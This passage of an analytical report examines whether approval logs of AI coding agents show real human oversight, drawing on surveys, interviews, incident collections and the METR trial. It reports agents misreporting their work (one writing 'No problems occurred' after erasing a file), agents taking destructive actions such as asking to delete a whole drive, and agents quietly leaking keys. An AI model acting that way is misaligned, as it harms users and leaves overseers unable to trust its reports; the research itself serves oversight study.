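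Users also make some decisions in the conversation instead of at an approval prompt. A user can write "don't push", and the classifier will block attempts to upload code until the user lifts the restriction. A user can also clear some blocks by writing that the action is allowed, but the message has to name what makes the action dangerous. For example, a force push can overwrite other people's work on a shared branch, so the user has to name the branch, not just write "you can force-push". Such a message is better evidence of understanding than a click, because the user can't write it without knowing which branch the agent would push to. An analyst who counts only answers to prompts will miss it.

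The log can also contain denials that no person made. On 6 November, Anthropic added a setting that denies any action that would otherwise wait for a user to answer a prompt, and lets the agent continue. A team that turned it on could log many denials while nobody was at the keyboard.

### Who still approves by hand

Before August, people answered prompts in Claude Code unless they had done something to avoid them, but many now have to change a setting to see them. The August change did not affect anyone who had pinned a different default, and administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health records, also start in Manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise. Other people are in Manual mode only because they use an older model that auto mode doesn't support.

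These people probably differ from the average user before August. Someone who declines auto mode may care more about reading commands, and someone at a hospital may handle more sensitive files. Anthropic published its 97% approval rate a week before the default changed, so comparing it with a November rate would mostly compare two different groups of users.

Following the same people over time doesn't fully solve this, because one person can use different modes for different work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes two engineers who do this. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding, often with three or four sessions at once. When Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf, he leaves auto mode and checks each review before it goes out. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, leaves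 auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand.

Suppose someone like Kunsman used to answer 100 prompts a week, 95 about routine work and 5 about live systems. He refused 2 of the routine prompts and 1 of the others, so his approval rate was 97%. If he moves the routine work to auto mode, he answers only the 5 prompts about live systems, and his approval rate drops to 80% even though he judges every command as before. To tell whether his judgment had changed, an analyst would have to compare the same person on the same kind of work.

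Vorwerck wrote the article about satisfied customers for Anthropic's own site, so it can't show how common this switching is. In Kunsman's case, "by hand" means switching to a mode called "accept edits". This mode still prompts him about many shell commands, but it lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, and even delete them with "rm", without a prompt. If he checks those edits and deletions too, he has to do it outside the permission prompt.

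### Effects that the prompt doesn't show

A user can read every word of a prompt without learning what the action will do. Zhong and colleagues gathered the best collection of such cases, 290 reports of file misuse by 13 agents. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and come mostly from GitHub's issue pages. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm done by the agent, 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness that nobody had shown to cause harm.

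Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and the approval record would usually contain nothing. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, as described earlier, and the record would contain an approval that looks like any other. Six reports apparently involved both problems. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output, so the exact counts depend partly on their definitions.

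In the model used above for approval rates, a user who always reads the prompt for "python3 setup.py" has an *r* of 1. But the problem isn't visible in the prompt, so the chance of recognising it (*d*) is close to 0 for experts and beginners alike. A user who also read the script before approving would leave the same "yes" in the log as one who read only the prompt.

Users may not see the effect of an action afterwards either. Where the reports showed whether and when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed at once, 10% later and 8% never. The 8% figure is surely too low for agents in general, because people who don't notice harm don't report it. The unnoticed cases in the collection came from security researchers and typically involved an agent quietly leaking a password or key.

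Agents' own accounts of their work were little help. In 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

Product teams can fix part of this by displaying more. Since 30 October, Claude Code hasn't let users approve an action from its list of recently blocked actions if they can't read it in full, for example because the terminal window is too short. That helps with long commands, but users can read all of "python3 setup.py" without seeing what the script does.

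Zhong and colleagues try a different approach with YoloFS, a layer of software between the agent and the user's files. In their example of a build with a malicious dependency, YoloFS lets the build start without a prompt, but interrupts when it tries to read the user's SSH key and names that file in the prompt. It also holds back all file changes until the user has reviewed them and decided whether to keep them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as before (99%), with fewer interruptions for the user.

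An approval in such a system would be better evidence that the user had checked the action, since the user would be responding to an effect rather than to a command that might have many effects. But a user could still accept the final batch of changes without reading it. The system was tested on benchmark tasks, which don't show how carefully people review those batches in everyday work.

Agents that do office work can sometimes describe an action's effect more directly than a shell command does. Claude Duet, an Anthropic agent that handles messages and business tasks, asks for approval before it makes a payment or sends a potentially sensitive message. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026), the request shows the action, its destination and its content, including the recipients. Every payment needs its own approval, so users can't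 approve all later payments at once. A log of Duet's payments should have fewer of these gaps than a log of shell commands, but it still wouldn't show whether the user had compared the amount with the invoice.

### Checks outside the product

Users also do a lot of checking that the agent's log can't record. Anthropic recommends "accept edits" mode to people who want to review changes after the agent has made them, either in their editor or with "git diff", a command that lists every changed line. A developer who follows this advice may read every line, but the permission record would contain no prompts or dwell times for those edits, the same as if the developer had never looked at them.

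The approval record also doesn't show when someone runs the tests in a separate terminal window or asks a colleague to look at the result. Zhou told Vorwerck that he once started an agent at 10 p.m. and it worked until 5 a.m., producing three pull requests. If he reviewed them on GitHub later that morning, he did so hours after the agent's last action and in another company's product.

Before auto mode existed, Zhou also built a prototype that sent each action to a small AI model. The model automatically approved the routine actions, about 90% of the total, and the prototype sent anything sensitive to a person for review in Slack, a messaging service. The reviewer may have thought hard about these decisions, but made them in Slack rather than at Claude Code's own prompt.

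An approval log can understate how much a user checks. Suppose an agent makes 100 edits. The user checks 20 at the prompt, lets the other 80 through and later reads 50 of those in an editor. Even an analyst who could tell which approvals involved real reading would count only 20% of the edits as checked, when the user had checked 70%.

The missing 50 checks, like others made after the fact, come too late to stop a password from leaking. They also tend to cover only the project's files, so someone could read every line of "git diff" and miss harm done elsewhere. In 42% of the incidents and attacks that Zhong and colleagues examined, the harm reached outside the project folder, to places such as system files and personal documents.

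An analyst could try to fill the gap with data from other products. A company that makes both the agent and the editor could record whether the user opened a changed file, and GitHub records who approves a pull request. But the approver may no longer be a person. In November 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Ship, a set of agents for GitHub. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports that one of these agents can approve pull requests under a policy the team writes. With the right settings, a change can go from pull request to finished product code without human involvement.

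Anthropic advises teams to let the approving agent only observe at first, and teams can send chosen kinds of change to a person. At Anthropic itself, Claude's review is one layer of a broader process, according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*. So people may still be reading many of these changes. An analyst who uses pull requests as evidence of outside checking now has to find out who or what approved each one.

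### What a model provider sees of other companies' agents

Anthropic at least makes the prompt in Claude Code. When another company builds an agent on Claude, that company also builds the harness, and Anthropic's view is much narrower. Take a shop whose agent handles refunds:

1. The shop's software sends the customer's complaint to Claude through the API.
2. Claude responds with a tool call to refund £40.
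3. The shop's software either asks an employee for approval or goes straight ahead.
4. The software makes the refund and sends the result back to Claude.

Anthropic's servers handle the messages in the first, second and fourth steps, but the third happens entirely on the shop's side. If an employee spends ten minutes comparing the refund with the order, Anthropic may receive the same messages as if the refund had gone through automatically, only later. The delay is weak evidence of a check, because the shop's software might also have been waiting for the bank.

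Refusals are easier to see than approvals. If the employee refuses an action, the shop's software will often send that refusal to Claude through the API so that Claude can try something else. A provider that searched its data for signs of human control would therefore find some refusals but miss most careful approvals. It would also struggle to calculate an approval rate, since it couldn't tell how many actions an employee had seen.

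Companies can also build on the Agent SDK, a kit containing the software behind Claude Code. According to Anthropic's documentation, the customer's own code can answer the kit's permission requests. That code might show each request to an employee and wait for an answer, or it might return "yes" every time. If no rule or code approves an action that needs approval, the kit denies it by default, without a human decision.

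The shop could record the third step itself, including who answered and how long they took. That record would be far better than anything Anthropic could infer from the API. But if the employee looked up the order in a separate sales system before clicking "yes", the shop would have to combine the two systems' logs to find any trace of the check.

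## Do developers who review code carefully also review actions carefully?

A developer who reads every changed line of code doesn't necessarily read the commands that the agent asks to run, because the two checks are quite different. Code stays in the project, where a developer can return to it at any time. When a permission prompt appears, the developer has to predict what an action will do, often in the middle of other work. If a command reads a password file, the finished code may not show it. Some checks never appear in logs, but researchers can learn about them by asking developers.

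### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers about how they review code and how they review agents' actions in August and September 2026. They recruited 124 through a community channel, mainly LinkedIn, and 79 through Prolific. Nearly two thirds lived in the United States, and 79% used Claude Code.

About half of the developers (105 of 202) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of those, 64 (61%) said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Of the other 97 developers, 65 (67%) said the same.

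The six-point gap could easily be due to chance. If the 67% is treated as exact, the rate among careful code reviewers could be anywhere from 45% to 74%, given the survey's margin of error. A survey would need about 1,000 developers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. Wu and colleagues found that many people who describe themselves as careful code reviewers also admit to approving actions without a close look, but this doesn't establish that the two habits are unrelated.

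The 61% is the share of these developers who said they skim prompts "often" or "very often" for at least one of the seven types of action Wu and colleagues asked about. It isn't the share of prompts they skim. Across all respondents, the share who often skimmed was lowest for reading secrets or other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%). If answers about different types were unrelated, 81% of developers would often skim at least one type even if only 21% did so for each (1 − 0.79⁷). The actual share was 64%, so the same people tend to skim several types.

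"Often" is also ambiguous. A developer who skims 20 of 100 prompts a week may answer "often", while one who skims 5 of 10 may answer "sometimes", although the second skims a larger share.

Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line views of what changed) were less likely to skim requests to read secrets, use personal or customer data, change production settings, or run destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check. But developers who consulted documentation skimmed requests to read secrets more often, so the pattern didn't hold across all review habits.

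### More autonomy and more known incidents

Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give an agent more freedom make up for it by checking its riskier requests more closely or by adding safeguards. They compared autonomy in 11 activities, such as planning and testing, with skimming of requests for the seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who granted more autonomy also skimmed more, with weak to moderate correlations (0.16 to 0.43). None of the 110 comparisons between autonomy and safeguards showed a clear relation.

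Some of this may be because two of the questions asked about nearly the same thing. A developer with a broad allow-rule might describe the actions it covers as approved without close review, and Wu and colleagues didn't ask about allow-rules. But they point out that autonomy in documentation and research wasn't related to skimming, which suggests that the questions didn't just measure one general attitude.

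More surprisingly, developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these 147 developers, 103 (70%) often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 20 (43%) of the 46 who knew of none. The 65 developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more skimming than others for six of the seven types of action.

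Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and skim more prompts. When Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, the odds of skimming were still 2.76 times as high among those who knew of incidents as among those who didn't. But they didn't adjust for the number of prompts, which may differ widely between two people who both use agents daily.

Another possibility is that developers who know the risks watch the agent as it works instead of studying each prompt. Fifty-seven percent of respondents said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. People may also pay less attention as requests repeat. Wu and colleagues propose testing both ideas in future studies.

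Each developer answered the survey only once, so the results can't show whether skimming came before or after learning of an incident. A developer might hear about a leaked password and go on skimming as before. Or they might have skimmed a prompt, leaked a password and learned about the risk that way. Some people may also be more willing than others to report problems of any kind, including their own shortcuts. Surveying the same developers several times could at least show whether their habits changed after they learned of an incident.

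### Tired, or confident that little can go wrong?

A developer can have good reasons for approving a request without reading it closely. Salerno and colleagues found both such reasons and signs of fatigue in their interviews and survey, but respondents didn't have to explain individual approvals.

| Reason for less scrutiny or easier approval | Evidence | What the person has judged |
|---|---|---|
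| There are too many requests | One interviewee said they couldn't get through them all | Nothing about the action |
| There is a deadline | Interviewees described approving or shipping work with little review | Nothing about the action |
| The requests look familiar | One interviewee "stopped caring" after similar requests | Perhaps that this one resembles earlier ones |
| The agent can only read | 98.1% of survey respondents were more likely to grant such access | That the action won't change anything |
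| The agent works in an isolated environment | 82.2% were more likely to grant permission | That any damage will stay inside it |
| Access is clearly limited | 81.3% were more likely to grant permission | That the action can reach only certain files or resources |

The percentages in the last three rows describe willingness to approve, not how closely people read. To know that a request only reads a file, a user has to look at it, at least briefly. But a user working in a disposable environment can decide before the session that nothing in it matters, then approve everything without reading. Three interviewees said they pay less attention in a controlled environment. Their quick approvals would look careless in a log, but they reflect a decision about risk. That decision can still be wrong, for example if the environment contains a password and has internet access.

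Being able to undo a mistake can also justify less checking. One interviewee relies on backups and on Git, which keeps earlier versions of a project. But this person is still wary of deletion and prefers to do it themselves. Their agent once asked to delete the whole C drive, even though it was working in a confined environment.

Familiarity is harder to classify, since a developer may approve a command quickly because they recognise it. The interviewee who stopped caring had at first worried about permissions "quite a bit", and it isn't clear whether they still noticed when a request was different.

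Other circumstances make people look more closely. In the survey, 63.6% said they check unexpected requests more carefully, and 30.8% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. Another question came closer to verification, with 67.3% saying they are less likely to approve a request that doesn't fit the task. But this extra care depends on attention, which fatigue reduces, and someone who is skimming may not notice that a request is unexpected.

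Many developers prefer to check an agent's work afterwards. Among respondents, 52.3% check the result once the agent has finished, and 40.2% let it run with little active monitoring. One interviewee does this for unit tests, which check small parts of a program, as long as the agent stays in its working directory. Another said that with three hours to deliver, they would read nothing, test the program and ship it if it worked. Only the first has limited what the agent can damage before the check. A third interviewee finds it hard to understand what the agent did if they see only the final result.

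A company could test why developers approve actions quickly by giving the agent access to live systems. If they approve quickly because the agent is isolated, they should slow down. If they are just as quick, fatigue or habit becomes a more likely reason, though they may also trust the agent.

### What METR's developers accepted and what they said they read

Neither survey includes records of what respondents did. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with both answers and records, although for code and not for permission prompts. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, followed 16 developers through 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which each developer could use AI. The developers mainly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet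 and completed most tasks in February and March 2025, so the acceptance figures are weak evidence about current agents.

The table compares the records with the answers developers gave in a survey at the end.

| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI output accepted in Cursor | Less than 44% | Cursor's usage data for 13 developers |
| Typically read every line of AI code they used | 75% | Exit survey |
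| Often needed to make major changes to AI code | 56% | Exit survey |
| Changed AI code at least a little | 100% | Exit survey |
| Time spent reviewing and cleaning up AI output | About 9% | Screen recordings of 44 tasks |

The low acceptance rate is consistent with developers being demanding reviewers, but it doesn't confirm that they read every line. The survey question covered only code that developers had included in their work, while the acceptance rate covers everything the AI offered. A developer could reject half of the AI's code because it failed a test, then read every line of the rest or none of it. Becker and colleagues also describe the acceptance data once as lines of code and once as "generations", which could be whole answers. A developer who accepts one 90-line answer and rejects nine one-line answers has accepted 10% of the answers but 91% of the lines.

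Review time is closer to what an analyst wants to measure. The labelled recordings lasted 68 minutes on average, so 9% is about six minutes per task if the recordings with AI were of typical length. At the reading speed of 20 to 40 lines a minute cited earlier, a developer could read 120 to 240 lines in six minutes, or fewer if some of that time went on cleaning up. An analyst could test a developer's claim to read every line by comparing the number of lines they had time to read with the number they used, but the published averages don't allow this.

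The 9% may also understate how much developers checked. People watched the recordings and labelled the activity in steps of about ten seconds. They had one label for reading AI output, but their instructions put looking at Git diffs under a general Git label and testing under separate labels. If a developer accepted the code and then reviewed it in Git, that review might therefore not have counted towards the 9%.

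The exit survey also had no question about how closely developers read the commands that Cursor's agent proposed. A developer who truthfully reported reading every line of code could still have approved every command without reading it.

### Where self-reports mislead

METR's trial shows that people can describe some parts of their work much better than others. Developers believed that AI had cut their time on tasks by 20%, but tasks with AI took 19% longer. Yet the times they reported for individual tasks gave nearly the same slowdown as recordings of those tasks, 24% compared with 25%. The percentage would be the same if everyone had understated their times by a tenth, but there is no sign that errors in the reported times caused the slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that METR's February 2026 follow-up found a much weaker effect among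 new recruits, though METR called that "very weak evidence".

It is harder for developers to estimate how often they skimmed prompts over the past month than to note how long a task took. Each approval takes a moment, and people are least likely to remember the ones they barely noticed. Someone who clicked "yes" without seeing that a command would read a password file also can't count it when reporting how often they approve such requests, so the 21% for secrets could be too low.

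People may also want to look careful. METR's exit survey began by asking for the developer's name, and METR was paying participants $150 an hour. Wu and colleagues' survey was anonymous, which should reduce exaggeration but may not eliminate it. Exaggeration can make the two habits appear linked when they aren't. Suppose that 50 of 100 developers review code carefully, and that 70% of both groups skim actions. If 5 developers who are careless about both claim to be careful about both, the share who admit to skimming becomes 64% (35 of 55) among those who say they review code carefully and 67% (30 of 45) among the rest. That alone would produce half of the six-point gap that Wu and colleagues found.

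Differing ideas of "close review" have the opposite effect. One developer may mean reading the words "python3 setup.py", while another means opening the file to see what it does. If these differences are unrelated to developers' habits, they add noise to the answers and make a real link between careful code review and careful approval look weaker than it is.

The way researchers ask also matters. Nearly half of Salerno and colleagues' 18 interviewees described only partial or no understanding of what their agents do, while 73.0% of survey respondents said they fully understood. The two groups may have differed, but having to explain an agent's behaviour may also reveal gaps in understanding that ticking a box doesn't. Even a sincere account can be wrong, as the eye-tracking study of code labelled as AI-written suggests.

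Despite these problems, self-reports contain information that logs lack. A developer can say that they approved a command because it ran in a disposable environment, or that they read the changes later in another program. Such answers are most useful when they concern one recent decision, because a researcher can then compare them with the log of that decision.

### A study that links answers, logs and recordings

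A better study would collect all three kinds of evidence from the same people while they work on their own projects:

1. Developers agree to a few weeks of screen recording and detailed logging, including the text of each command.
2. After a small random sample of prompts, a short question asks what the command would do and why they approved or refused it. The command is no longer on the screen.
3. At the end, developers answer Wu and colleagues' questions about code review and action approval.
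4. Reviewers who haven't seen those answers judge from the recordings whether the developer opened the relevant files, inspected the diff or checked the result later.

Suppose a developer says they rarely approve deletions without close review, but the log shows 40 deletions approved in about a second each. Their answer was fair if the recording shows that they had already read the list of files in a plan, but wrong if they had never opened the plan and couldn't say what the agent was deleting. Researchers could then compare how closely the developer checked code and actions without relying on the developer's own idea of "close".

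Recording would probably change some behaviour. Several of METR's developers said taking part had sometimes led them to use AI more than was productive. As with planted test actions, comparing behaviour with earlier logs would help measure the change.

No published study appears to link all three for agents' permission prompts, but two studies from September 2026 use parts of the design. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) links the messages that experienced developers sent a coding agent with their screen recordings, test results and explanations after the task. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) tests an interface for overseeing agents' changes. Its participants recorded their screens during three 15-minute tasks, then exported the application's log. They then took a comprehension test lasting about 20 minutes, in which they could look at the existing material but couldn't ask the agent for help, and finished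 with a survey. The researchers removed names and group labels before scoring the answers. Researchers could use a similar test to ask developers what their approved commands did, including commands that left no trace in the code.
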